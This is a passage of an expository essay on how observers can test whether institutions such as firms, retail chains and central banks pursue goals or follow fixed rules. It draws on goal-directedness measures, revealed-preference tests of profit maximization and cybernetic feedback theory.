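The odds are overwhelming that the habitual firm is a device. The odds of being an agent are only about four to one for the firm that errs and 17 to one for the firm that never errs. The goal has little advantage because "book wherever tax is lower" is itself a short rule from inputs to outputs, much as with the thermostat. The goal would have a larger advantage if the firm had to find low tax through hundreds of different treaties and rates, because a table of responses would then be long and the goal would still be short.

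### Where MEG can mislead

The habitual firm's score also depends on conditions that it ignores. If A were always cheaper, the firm would score the maximum of 0.69 without checking tax rates. If each country were cheaper half the time, it would score zero. If A were cheaper for only 20 per cent of sales, it would score 0.19 again, because without the minus sign, reliably paying the higher tax also counts. The firm behaves the same way in every case, which is one reason to test an institution by changing the conditions it faces.

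The choice of variables can reverse the result. If an analyst allows "have sales booked in A" as a goal, the habitual firm pursues it perfectly. The goal then gives a surprise of 4.6 nats, against 7.4 for the rules, so the firm counts as an agent. This is the triviality problem again, although a finance director may really want sales booked in A, perhaps to satisfy a local regulator.

It is also hard to tell ends from means with MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, its MEG score for that variable must be at least as high as its score for the target. For example, if a company can raise its long-run value only through its yearly cash flow, it will score at least as high for cash flow as for long-run value. This helps researchers who can't wait decades for data, but a high score for cash flow doesn't show that the company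 pursues cash flow for its own sake.

The practical obstacle is still working out what each option would have led to in the institution's environment. A tax table shows this in the booking example, but for most institutions someone has to estimate it.

Nobody appears to have computed either score from a real institution's record. Both papers tested their measures on small grids, and research has since turned to AI agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour in altered environments with a search for goals in its internal states. But economists have made similar comparisons, two of which show how much the results depend on the estimated environment.

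### One price in every store

A supermarket chain's customers in rich and poor districts respond differently to price. Economists measure this response by price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If a store's elasticity e is the same at every price, its most profitable price is the unit cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). For a product that costs the chain $1, a store with an elasticity of 2 should charge $2, and a store with an elasticity of 3 should charge $1.50. A chain that maximizes profit would therefore charge different prices in these stores, while a chain that follows the rule "same price everywhere" would not.

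The rule of charging the same price in every store describes retail chains' pricing well. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and local competition vary widely. Using their estimates of demand, they calculate that the median chain gives up about $16 million of profit a year by not setting the most profitable prices. One explanation they discuss is managerial inertia.

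This is good evidence against the claim that chains set each store's price to maximize profit there. But the profit a chain loses does not measure how badly that hypothesis predicts prices. If the chain above charged $1.75 in both stores, it would miss each store's best price by 25 cents but lose only about 2 per cent of the profit on that product in one store and between 5 and 6 per cent in the other. Profit changes slowly near its peak, so a firm can earn close to the maximum while setting prices by a quite different rule.

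Profit does better at explaining differences in average prices between chains. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that these differences broadly match what profit maximization would predict. So a chain may set its general price level with profit in mind, then apply it in every store out of habit.

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, interpret the uniform prices differently. They estimated demand for 2,000 brands store by store and found that, within a local market, customers respond to prices much more similarly in stores of the same chain than in stores of different retailers. They also found that a retailer can't easily detect statistical differences in price elasticity between its stores from its own data. On this account, a chain that wants profit may charge one price because it has no reliable evidence that its stores differ.

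If some of the estimated differences between stores are noise, the $16 million overstates what the median chain could gain. But a profit-seeking chain that was unsure about demand could vary its prices for a few months to find out, and the possible gain would pay for a good deal of experimenting. Uniform pricing may also have other advantages, such as avoiding complaints from customers who compare stores. The evidence that chains price uniformly is much stronger than the evidence about why they do.

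### A central bank as rule or goal-seeker

The closest thing to an agent-versus-device test on a real institution is a test of the Federal Reserve. Economists often model a central bank as following a fixed formula that sets the interest rate from last quarter's rate, inflation and output growth. Central bankers deny that they work this way and say they choose whatever rate best serves their objectives.

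Chen, Kirsanova and Leith (2016), in *How Optimal is US Monetary Policy?*, used data from 1961 to 2008 to test whether a goal or a fixed formula better describes how the US central bank sets interest rates. In their goal-based model, the bank tries to minimise a weighted sum of squared terms for inflation, changes in inflation, output and consumption. In the version that fitted best, the bank solves this problem again each quarter and is not bound by earlier promises. They called the evidence for this version over the formula "strong", even though they gave the formula an extra random term that helped it fit.

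A model of a bank that had the same kind of objectives but always kept its promises fitted the data worse than the formula did. Whether a goal fits better than a rule can therefore depend on how the analyst assumes the institution pursues that goal.

Chen and colleagues also let the weight on inflation switch between a high and a low value. They estimate that the Fed became stricter about inflation in 1982, relaxed for a time after the stock market crash of 1987, and relaxed again after the dot-com crash of 2000. Ignoring such changes made the models fit worse and distorted their ranking, as it did for the triangle that changed balloons. The changes didn't coincide exactly with the arrival of new chairmen. Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, three years before the Fed became stricter, and Alan Greenspan was chairman during both relaxations, so an analyst who let the goal change only when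 a new chairman arrived would have missed these shifts.

The comparison still depends on a small model of the American economy, whose estimated parameters change with how the bank is described. Chen and colleagues estimate the parameter for how strongly households' past consumption shapes their current consumption at 0.83 if they assume the Fed follows the formula, and at 0.39 if they assume it pursues objectives without commitment. So the data favour a goal-seeking bank combined with one kind of household over a formula-following bank combined with another.

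### How much depends on the observer

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, explain why it is hard to separate a system's goal from its beliefs. In their mathematical framework, an observer attributes to a system both a goal and an environment that the system "believes" it is in. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would be the best way to reach that goal in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and that most have many. A retail chain that seeks profit and believes its stores are alike will set the same prices as a chain that knows they differ and doesn't care. Prices alone cannot distinguish the two chains, but evidence about what the managers know might.

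Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further, arguing that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference the observer picks. The frame fixes the boundary of the system, the causal variables that describe it, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. For example, a firm that always books its profits where tax is lower adapts to tax rates if any change in its behaviour counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule it follows counts.

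Where an observer draws the boundary of a system matters particularly for institutions. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) illustrates this with a gas in two chambers and a demon that opens a door only for molecules moving from right to left. The gas ends up on the left however it started, so an observer who looks at the gas alone could say that its goal is to shrink. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the apparent goal disappears, because the memory keeps a record of the starting point and different starting points no longer lead to the same outcome. In a retail chain, an observer who draws the boundary around one store sees prices that hardly respond to local customers, while an observer who draws it around the whole chain sees an average price that roughly fits a goal of profit.

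Rajcic and Søgaard point out that MEG is hard to apply to rivals. It models a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Two mice that watch each other while racing for the cheese break this assumption, because the best move for each depends on how the other reasons. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the researcher has to assume in advance whether the mice cooperate or compete. The same problem arises with competing supermarkets and with states.

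Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they argue this philosophically, without a formal proof, and they mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames. Rajcic and Søgaard can accept goal-directedness measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. Observers may disagree about whether "sales in A" is a real goal for the firm that books everything in A, but no frame lets the low-tax goal predict the bookings better than the habit does.

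## Whether firms' choices fit profit maximization

The tests of retail chains and the Federal Reserve required estimates of what each option would have led to. A revealed-preference test requires less information, because it takes a firm's alternatives from the firm's own record. Chambers and Echenique describe a researcher who observes a firm's prices and output but not its technology, the set of production plans it could carry out. If the firm carried out a plan in one year, that plan was possible, at least in that year. The researcher can then check whether the same plan would have earned more in another year than the plan the firm chose that year.

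Chambers and Rehbeck (2024), in *Testing Profit Maximization in the U.S. Cement Industry*, trace this approach to papers that Afriat and Hanoch and Rothschild published in 1972. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, calls the condition the weak axiom of profit maximization (WAPM), a name from a paper of 1984. Write p_t for the prices in year t and y_t for the firm's plan, counting outputs as positive and inputs as negative, so that p_t · y_t is the firm's profit. Suppose that the technology does not change and that the firm cannot influence prices. If it chose the most profitable plan every year, then

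p_t · y_t ≥ p_t · y_s for every pair of years s and t.

For example, a firm sells its product at 10 in year 1 and pays 5 for each unit of labour. It makes 10 units of output with 8 units of labour, for a profit of 100 − 40 = 60. In year 2 the wage rises to 8 and the price stays at 10. The firm makes 12 units of output with 10 units of labour, for a profit of 120 − 80 = 40. At year-1 prices, the year-2 plan would have earned 120 − 50 = 70. The firm fails the test because it earned 10 less in year 1 than it would have with the year-2 plan.

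Adding the inequalities for two years gives (p_t − p_s) · (y_t − y_s) ≥ 0. If only the wage changes, a profit-maximizing firm must not use more labour when the wage rises. The firm in the example used more, so no unchanging technology could make both of its choices optimal.

But the firm may have bought a better machine between the two years. In that case the year-2 plan was not possible in year 1, and the only fair comparison is at year-2 prices. At those prices the year-1 plan would have earned 100 − 64 = 36, less than the 40 the firm made, so the firm passes. Researchers who allow for technical change therefore compare each year only with earlier years, assuming that firms can still use their earlier methods.

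### What passing means

Varian showed that for any record that satisfies WAPM, one can construct a technology that would make all the firm's choices optimal. One such technology allows only the plans the firm carried out and more wasteful versions of them, though the firm's real technology may have been much better.

Suppose the firm in the example had cut back in year 2 and made 8 units of output with 5 units of labour. It would have earned 40 that year, and the same plan would have earned 55 in year 1, so the firm passes. Its engineers may know that 8 units of labour could have made 11 units of output all along, for a profit of 70 in year 1. But the firm never did this, so the missed opportunity doesn't appear in its record.

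A weaker condition, the weak axiom of cost minimization, tests only whether the firm produces its output at the lowest cost. At each year's input prices, the inputs the firm used that year must cost no more than those it used in any other year when it produced at least as much. Every profit maximizer must satisfy this, but a firm that minimizes costs can still produce an amount that doesn't maximize profit. The firm that failed WAPM passes the cost test. Its labour cost 40 in year 1, and the labour it used to produce more in year 2 would have cost 50 at year 1's wage. The firm can't fail the test in year 2, because it produced less in every other year.

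### Near misses and lucky passes

A firm fails the test of exact maximization if it has one violation in decades of data, however small the loss. Varian argues that exact maximization is not a very interesting hypothesis, and that researchers should instead measure how much profit a firm gave up. The proposed measure is (p_t · y_s)/(p_t · y_t) − 1, the extra profit from the better plan as a share of actual profit. In the example it is 70/60 − 1, or about 17 per cent. Varian suggests 5 per cent as a reasonable limit for calling a firm more or less an optimizer. The measure becomes erratic when profit is close to zero, so Tauer and Stefanides (1997), in *Success in Maximizing Profits and Reasons for Profit Deviation on Dairy Farms*, divide the extra profit by receipts instead, which gives 10 per cent in the example.

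A pass also means little if a firm could easily have passed by luck. In a study of consumers, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that choices are random and reject it only if the data give enough evidence of near-maximization. They use a permutation test, and the same idea provides a baseline for firms.

If a firm's plans were shuffled randomly among the years, at most one order could pass, barring ties, because a passing order must have a higher total profit than any other. The chance of passing by luck is therefore at most one in two with two years of data, and at most one in 6 quadrillion with 18 years. A pass over that many years would be remarkable, but we learn little from a failure alone, so the number of violations is more informative. In a shuffled record, half of the comparisons are violations on average.

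### What the farm studies found

Most of the firm-level evidence comes from farms, which often keep detailed accounts for many years. Featherstone, Moghnieh and Goodwin (1995), in *Farm-level nonparametric analysis of cost-minimization and profit-maximization behavior*, studied 289 Kansas farms from 1973 to 1990. They grouped spending into eight inputs, such as labour, fertilizer and machinery, and sales into crops and livestock, then divided each amount by a published price index to estimate quantities.

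Every farm violated both axioms. For profit, the average shortfall was 40 per cent, and even the best farm's was 10.8 per cent. Featherstone and colleagues then counted a farm as failing only if its average shortfall was above 10 per cent. They call this a stochastic test, although the 10 per cent is a limit on the size of the loss, not a probability. All 289 farms failed for profit maximization and 171 for cost minimization. When the researchers allowed for technical change, 276 still failed for profit and 138 for costs.

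Later work on Kansas found much the same. *Farm Level Nonparametric Analysis of Profit Maximization Behavior with Measurement Error*, by Zereyesus, Featherstone and Langemeier, examined 377 farms from 1988 to 2007 and found that all of them violated the weak axiom of profit maximization (WAPM). Tauer's *Do New York Dairy Farmers Maximize Profits?* (1994) compared 11 years of plans on each of 49 dairy farms. On average, 36.9 per cent of earlier plans would have earned more than the plan the farm chose. Every farm had such violations, and the lowest rate was 13 per cent.

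Tauer and Stefanides studied 70 New York dairy farms over nine years and adjusted their outputs for estimated technical progress. They compared each farm's profit in each year with the most it could have earned from any of its other plans. The average shortfall was 20 per cent of receipts, ranging from 8 per cent on one farm to 61 per cent on another. Older and better-educated farmers did somewhat better, but the farms' recorded characteristics explained very little of the variation.

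The counts of violations, before any allowance for technical change, are strikingly close to what shuffled plans would produce:

| Study | Comparisons per farm | Average violations | Expected if plans were shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featherstone and colleagues, Kansas | 306 | 158.6 | 153 |
| Zereyesus and colleagues, Kansas | 380 | 191.5 | 190 |
| Tauer, New York | 110 | about 54 | 55 |
| Tauer and Stefanides, New York | 72 | 36.6 | 36 |

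Violations of profit maximization are not enough to conclude that farmers choose at random. If relative prices barely change between two years, one year's plan will usually be more profitable at both years' prices. A harvest after good rain is also more profitable than a harvest after drought at almost any prices. When one plan is more profitable at both years' prices, that pair of years adds exactly one violation, whatever the farmer does.

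Only the other pairs show how a farm responds to prices. In these, either each plan was the better of the two at its own year's prices, or each was the better at the other year's. On the average farm in the earlier Kansas study, pairs with both plans wrong outnumbered pairs with both right by between five and six, out of 153 pairs in all. This isn't evidence that farmers respond well to prices, and it is only weak evidence that they respond perversely, because the farms faced the same prices and similar weather.

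In *Application of the Adjusted Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization*, Dooley, Shadbolt and colleagues (2017) used 1,785 pairs of records from New Zealand dairy farms to test whether the current year's plan earned more, at current prices, than the previous year's would have. It did so significantly more often than chance in two of the years, but significantly less often than chance in two others and overall. The farms rely on pasture, whose growth depends on the climate and does not appear in the accounts.

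Poor records might also explain some failures. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, show that ignoring measurement error can lead researchers to reject maximization by consumers too often. Zereyesus and colleagues calculated how inaccurate each farm's records would have to be for its choices to fit profit maximization. On average, the typical error would have to be at least 23 per cent of a quantity's mean, or 11 per cent if technology could improve. They contrast this with Lim and Shumway's earlier study of each state's total farm output, in which errors of about 3 per cent were enough in nearly every state.

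### What else a failure can mean

Farmers choose what to plant before they know the weather or the price at harvest, but the test uses what they produced. Suppose a farm plants the same seed on the same land in two years with identical prices, and gets more rain and a larger harvest in the second. The second year's harvest would have earned more in the first year, so the farm fails the test even though it made no mistake. A farmer who dislikes risk may also knowingly give up some expected profit for a safer crop.

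Risk might explain why the Kansas farms did better at minimizing costs than at maximizing profit. Tauer and Stefanides note that a firm unsure only about the price of its output should still minimize costs, even if it dislikes risk. This does not hold if the firm is also unsure how much it will produce, as farmers usually are.

In *Nonparametric Tests of Cost Minimizing Behavior*, Ray and Bhadra (1993) found strong evidence that farms in West Bengal, India, did not minimize their overall costs. According to Featherstone and colleagues, 90 of the 149 farms in that study could have cut their costs by more than 30 per cent, while none of the Kansas farms exceeded this level on average. But when Ray and Bhadra treated some inputs as fixed and tested only whether farmers minimized the remaining costs, the violations were much less serious. They attribute the overall failure mainly to imperfect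 markets for land and capital. A farmer who cannot rent another field or get a loan may still be making the best use of the land and equipment they have.

Market power causes a different problem, because a large firm's output affects the price. Suppose a monopolist's product costs 2 a unit to make. In year 1 it can sell Q units at a price of 18 − Q, so it maximizes profit by selling 8 units at a price of 10, for a profit of 64. In year 2 demand is stronger and it can sell Q units at 22 − Q, so it sells 10 at a price of 12. Those 10 units would have earned 80 at the year-1 price of 10, so the monopolist fails WAPM even though it maximized profit in both years. It could not actually have earned that 80, because selling 10 units in year 1 would have lowered the price to 8 and the profit to 60.

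### The cement industry

Chambers and Rehbeck applied the test to the American cement industry from 1993 to 1998. They had only industry totals for cement and for inputs such as limestone, fuel and labour, but they knew which of 118 firms operated in each year. They checked whether the totals could be divided among the firms so that every firm satisfied WAPM. If they could not, Chambers and Rehbeck calculated the smallest total profit the firms must have given up.

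If technology did not change and no firm made a loss, the industry gave up at least $755.1 million in profit (in 1996 dollars), or about $1.1 million per firm per year. Without the condition that no firm made a loss, the figure falls to $348 million. If technology could also improve every year, it falls to zero, and the industry's choices fit profit maximization. Chambers and Rehbeck consider unchanging technology more realistic, because the industry updated only six of its kilns in this period.

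Their test assumes that firms cannot influence prices, which is doubtful for cement. The four largest firms made about a third of the output in 1997, and prices differed between regions. Chambers and Rehbeck present the failure as confirmation that the industry is not competitive. It would be poor evidence that cement firms do not seek profit, since a firm that held back output to keep prices up could fail for the same reason as the monopolist above. Like Fama's tests of market efficiency, this one tests two hypotheses at once, here that firms maximize profit and that they cannot influence prices.

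Researchers can build market power into the test, but they then need to know more about demand and costs. Asplund, in *A Test of Profit Maximization*, studied the Swedish Tobacco Monopoly's sales of moist snuff between 1917 and 1959. Snuff is addictive, so a low price today can raise sales later, and Asplund's model allows for this. The monopoly still charged well below the price that would have maximized the expected value of its profits over time. This is better evidence against profit maximization than the cement result, if the model of demand is right. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) notes that a test of how firms behave also tests the assumed model of their marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

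### Bidding for electricity in Texas

In the Texas electricity market, researchers could work out both costs and demand. Most power there is sold under contracts, but in the early 2000s the grid operator also ran an auction to cover last-minute differences between supply and demand. Each firm submitted a schedule of how much it would increase or cut generation at different prices. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied bids for weekday evenings from September 2001 to January 2003.

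They calculated each firm's marginal cost from the fuel efficiency of its running plants and the price of fuel. They then subtracted rivals' offers from total demand to find how much power the firm could have sold at each price. From these figures, they worked out the firm's most profitable bids at different levels of demand. They scored each firm on a scale where staying out of the auction earns 0 per cent and the best possible bids earn 100.

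| Firm | Average sales with the best bids (megawatts) | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 507 | 79% |
| TXU | 441 | 39% |
| Calpine | 408 | 37% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 396 | 6% |
| City of Bryan | 56 | 45% |
| Brownsville | 42 | 50% |
| South Houston Green Power | 7 | 0% |

Reliant, which had much at stake, came close to maximizing profit, while many smaller firms gained almost nothing. Two would have done better by staying out. An extra 1,000 megawatts of potential sales was associated with a score 52 percentage points higher, or 86 points higher among firms that did their own bidding. Since no firm's potential sales were much above 500 megawatts, the first figure implies a difference of only about 26 points between the smallest and largest firms. Size alone explained 15 per cent of the variation, and the small municipal utilities of Bryan and Brownsville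 did better than TXU.

The weaker firms typically asked too much to generate extra power and offered to pay too little to generate less. On one evening, Guadalupe's marginal cost was $28 per megawatt-hour, but it offered to generate more only at $33 or above and less only at $11 or below, so it rarely sold anything.

The firm's managers could have done better using public information. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule of responding to rivals' bids from three days earlier, which firms could work out from published data. On average, the rule would have earned the firm $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best bids in hindsight. Dislike of risk doesn't explain why the firm earned less, since in their model the best bid is the same whatever a firm's attitude to risk. They consider collusion unlikely because it would have had to include the small firms but not the large ones.

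Even a simple trading desk, though, would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, one market participant estimated. Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that small firms may have had too little to gain. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), a later study of the same market, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues calculated that bidding well instead of staying out would have been worth between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year, depending on the firm. They think these gains would have justified the expense. They extrapolated from a busy evening hour to the whole year, so the true gains may have been smaller. The auction also handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the power traded, and a firm that bid badly in it may have done well in its contracts.

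Firms in the 2008 study learned slowly, with scores rising by about 3 percentage points every 100 days. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) found in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* that firms, especially smaller ones, forecast remarkably badly, which may be one reason such errors persist. In randomized trials, better use of data and stronger incentives improved the forecasts modestly, but the improvement did not last into later rounds.

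### Profit against a rival rule

The farm studies did not compare profit maximization with a rival rule, so they cannot show which would have predicted the farms' choices better. Cost minimization had fewer violations, but it is a weak rival. A farm with one product that always used the same amount of each input per tonne would satisfy the cost axiom without considering prices, because a larger harvest would always cost more. We would therefore expect fewer violations of cost minimization whether farmers used fixed amounts of inputs per tonne or tried to limit their spending.

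An experiment in the vegetable markets of Kolkata, India, comes closer to separating profit-seeking from habit. Banerjee, Fischer and colleagues, in *Do Microenterprises Maximize Profits?*, subsidized vendors in some markets to sell additional produce. The vendors' profits rose by more than 60 per cent, not counting the subsidy. When the subsidy ended, many stopped selling the extra produce, although they knew it was profitable. Because they had already sold it, the usual doubt about whether the more profitable choice was possible does not apply.

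If profit means take-home pay, these vendors did not maximize it. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that vendors found the extra work burdensome and feared punishment for breaking local norms against competing. An economist who takes effort and punishment into account could still say that the vendors did what was best for them. But that would be a different hypothesis, and economists would have to measure how much effort and punishment mattered to vendors before using it to predict which ones would stop.

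Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues used the Texas auction to compare two models of how firms bid. In the first, every firm makes the most profitable response to its rivals' actual bids. In the second, called a cognitive hierarchy, a level-0 firm sells or buys only what it needs to meet its contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 firm maximizes profit assuming that all its rivals are at level 0. A firm at any higher level maximizes profit assuming that its rivals are spread over the levels below its own. The researchers used the bids to estimate how a firm's level depends on its size.

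The cognitive hierarchy model explained 67 per cent of the variation in firms' actual profits, compared with 49 per cent for the best-response hypothesis. The model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the bids, so they refitted it without the two months when a large nuclear generator was out of service and used it to predict profits in those months. It explained 56 per cent of the variation, compared with 25 per cent for the best-response hypothesis.

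For most of these firms, profit maximization with correct beliefs about rivals predicts worse than the alternative. But firms above level 0 in the alternative model still seek profit; they just underestimate their rivals. The smallest of the 12 firms in the model had an estimated chance of about 50 per cent of being at level 0, and so bidding by habit, while the largest firms behaved much like full profit maximizers. Large and small firms also responded differently to the nuclear outage, which made the rest of the market less able to replace a firm's power and so gave each firm a reason to bid more steeply. The three largest firms did so, but the three smallest did not respond to the outage, even though they adjusted their bids when their own costs changed.

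## Whether an institution holds a variable steady through feedback

Cyberneticians look for a quantity that stays almost constant despite outside disturbances because the system counteracts them. Unlike a revealed-preference test for plans that would have earned more, this test doesn't require a list of the institution's alternatives, but an observer has to know how far the quantity would have moved if the system had done nothing.

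### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purpose in terms that apply to machines as well as animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose as feedback.

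Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo has such a condition, but a clock does not, even though it runs in an orderly way. They admit that this definition is vague, so they define "teleological" behaviour more narrowly, as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The system responds to its error, the difference between its present state and the goal, in a way that reduces it. Positive feedback adds to the original signal instead of correcting it.

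A failure to find feedback does not show that an institution lacks a purpose. A state that fires an unguided rocket has a purpose even though nobody can steer the rocket after launch. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but one of its own examples is a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim.

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definition covers a compass needle, which returns to north whenever someone pushes it away. Few people would say that the needle has a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that it seemed desirable to count its movement as purposeful. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) offers a better answer. The magnetic field alone determines where the needle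 comes to rest, as the wind does for a weathervane, whereas a feedback system compares what it senses with an internal reference value.

### How much a regulator can achieve

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on regulation in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In the table below, a disturbance determines the row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

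| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator whose target is outcome *a* can always reach it by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it loses response γ, disturbance 3 will lead to *b* or *c*. If it can only respond with α, the disturbance alone determines the outcome.

Ashby's law of requisite variety generalizes this. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In logarithms,

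V_O ≥ V_D − V_R,

where the terms are the variety of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. With eight disturbances (3 bits) and two responses (1 bit), at least four outcomes (2 bits) remain.

An institution with enough responses can still fail to control a variable, because those responses may have the wrong effects. A central bank with one interest rate has this problem if it must steady both prices and employment. A lower rate supports both when spending collapses, but when oil becomes scarce, prices rise while employment falls, and a rate change that helps one makes the other worse.

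Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He concluded that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had only the power of one man as a regulator, because regulation cannot exceed the regulator's capacity to pass on information. Ashby left this claim for future testing. Stafford Beer later used the law in a model of how organizations divide up the work of regulation.

A regulator that responds only to error also can never control perfectly, because the steadier it holds a variable, the less information that variable carries about disturbances. The thermostat of a water bath, for example, cannot react to someone approaching with a cold flask until the water cools. A regulator that senses the cause directly can do better. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. Its skin senses the cold,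 and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's title suggests that any institution that regulates well must contain a model of what it regulates. Their theorem is much weaker.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability, as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by using only the response whose outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcomes. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule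 a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a more complicated regulator may do equally well without being a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth adds that their proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. He also notes that a regulator that merely copied this state would count as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes the assumption of perfect knowledge, but a regulator still needs to do very little to count as a model. If an economy were so stable that a fixed interest rate kept inflation constant, a central bank that never changed its rate would qualify. So would a bank that held inflation at 40 per cent, because the theorem measures success by low entropy, which requires only that outcomes be predictable.

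Wentworth proves a stronger result under stricter conditions. If information arrives in stages, the regulator stores no more of it than necessary, and later information determines which of many different decisions the regulator faces, then the best regulator must store the equivalent of a probability for each possible state of the system. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial.

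*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the strong reading of the original theorem, on which regulation needs internal models, but denies that the theorem bears on consciousness. Central banks publish their models of the economy, so we know they use them, but steady inflation alone would not prove that they do.

### The test for the controlled variable

William T. Powers, who placed his work on inner purposes beside that of Rosenblueth and colleagues, argued that a feedback system acts to control what it perceives. The periodical *Closed Loop* illustrates this with a game in which two people pull on rubber bands knotted together, and one of them tries to keep the knot over a mark. That player's finger soon mirrors every movement of the other's, and the knot hardly moves.

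Powers's test turns this into a procedure:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb that variable, or wait for something else to disturb it.
3. Work out how far it would have moved if nothing had opposed the disturbance, and compare this with how far it did move.
4. If it moved much less, find what opposed the disturbance and check that the system was responsible.
5. Block that action, or the system's view of the variable, and see whether control fails.

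If the variable moves as far as it would have without control, the guess was wrong and the observer tries another.

The fourth step matters because a variable can stay steady without feedback. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell absorbs blows, with a fencer, who has to watch and parry them. A mining company that has sold ten years' output at a fixed price is like the tortoise. Its revenue per tonne stays the same when the market price falls, even though the company does nothing in response.

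The first guess about which variable is being controlled can be wrong, even when it seems obvious. Two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target, and seemed to be controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target. But they did worse when the cursor and target were further apart horizontally. A simulation that controlled the angle between cursor and target accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in performance across these separations, while one that controlled distance accounted for 51 per cent. The distance model could also match the people's performance, but only with an extra adjustment for each wider separation. Similarly, a ministry that seems to control unemployment may be controlling only the published figure. To tell which, an observer would need an event that changes one without the other, such as a change in who counts as unemployed.

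### Friedman's thermostat

The usual test for a connection between two quantities, whether they rise and fall together, fails badly in a system with a good controller. The economist Milton Friedman compared the Federal Reserve to a thermostat in a 2003 newspaper article, and others, notably Nick Rowe, have since explained the statistical lesson.

Let D be the temperature a room would have without heating, H the warming from the heater, and T the actual temperature, so that T = D + H. The target is 20 degrees. A perfect controller supplies H = 20 − D. An ordinary thermostat responds to error. The one in this example supplies nine degrees of warming for every degree the room is below target.

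| Room without heating (D) | Perfect controller: heating | Room | Error-driven controller: heating | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Under the perfect controller, the heating varies and the room temperature doesn't, so a statistician will find no correlation between them and may conclude that the heater is useless. Including the outside cold in the analysis doesn't help, because the heating exactly offsets the cold and nobody can separate their effects. The error-driven controller is even more misleading, because the room is coldest when the heater works hardest, so heating appears to cool it. Yin argues more generally in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that one-way causal analysis does not apply to a control system with negative feedback.

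A disconnected heater would also show no correlation with the temperature of a steady room, so the absence of a correlation is not evidence of control either. Better evidence is that the heating changes to offset the disturbance and the room's temperature changes much less than it otherwise would. In the last two columns, a ten-degree change in D changes the room's temperature by only one degree.

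Measuring the heater's effect requires changes in heating that the temperature didn't cause, such as those from a faulty valve. In *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (2004), Christina and David Romer looked for similar changes in the Federal Reserve's interest rates. They used the Fed's internal forecasts to remove the rate changes that responded to expected conditions. The remaining changes had large effects on output and prices.

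### A central bank with an inflation target

Britain's record seems to show an institution holding inflation steady through feedback. Inflation exceeded 20 per cent in 1975, and the government adopted an inflation target in 1992. Since 1997, when the Bank of England gained the power to set interest rates, its governor has had to write an open letter to the finance minister if inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target. No governor had to write one for almost the first ten years.

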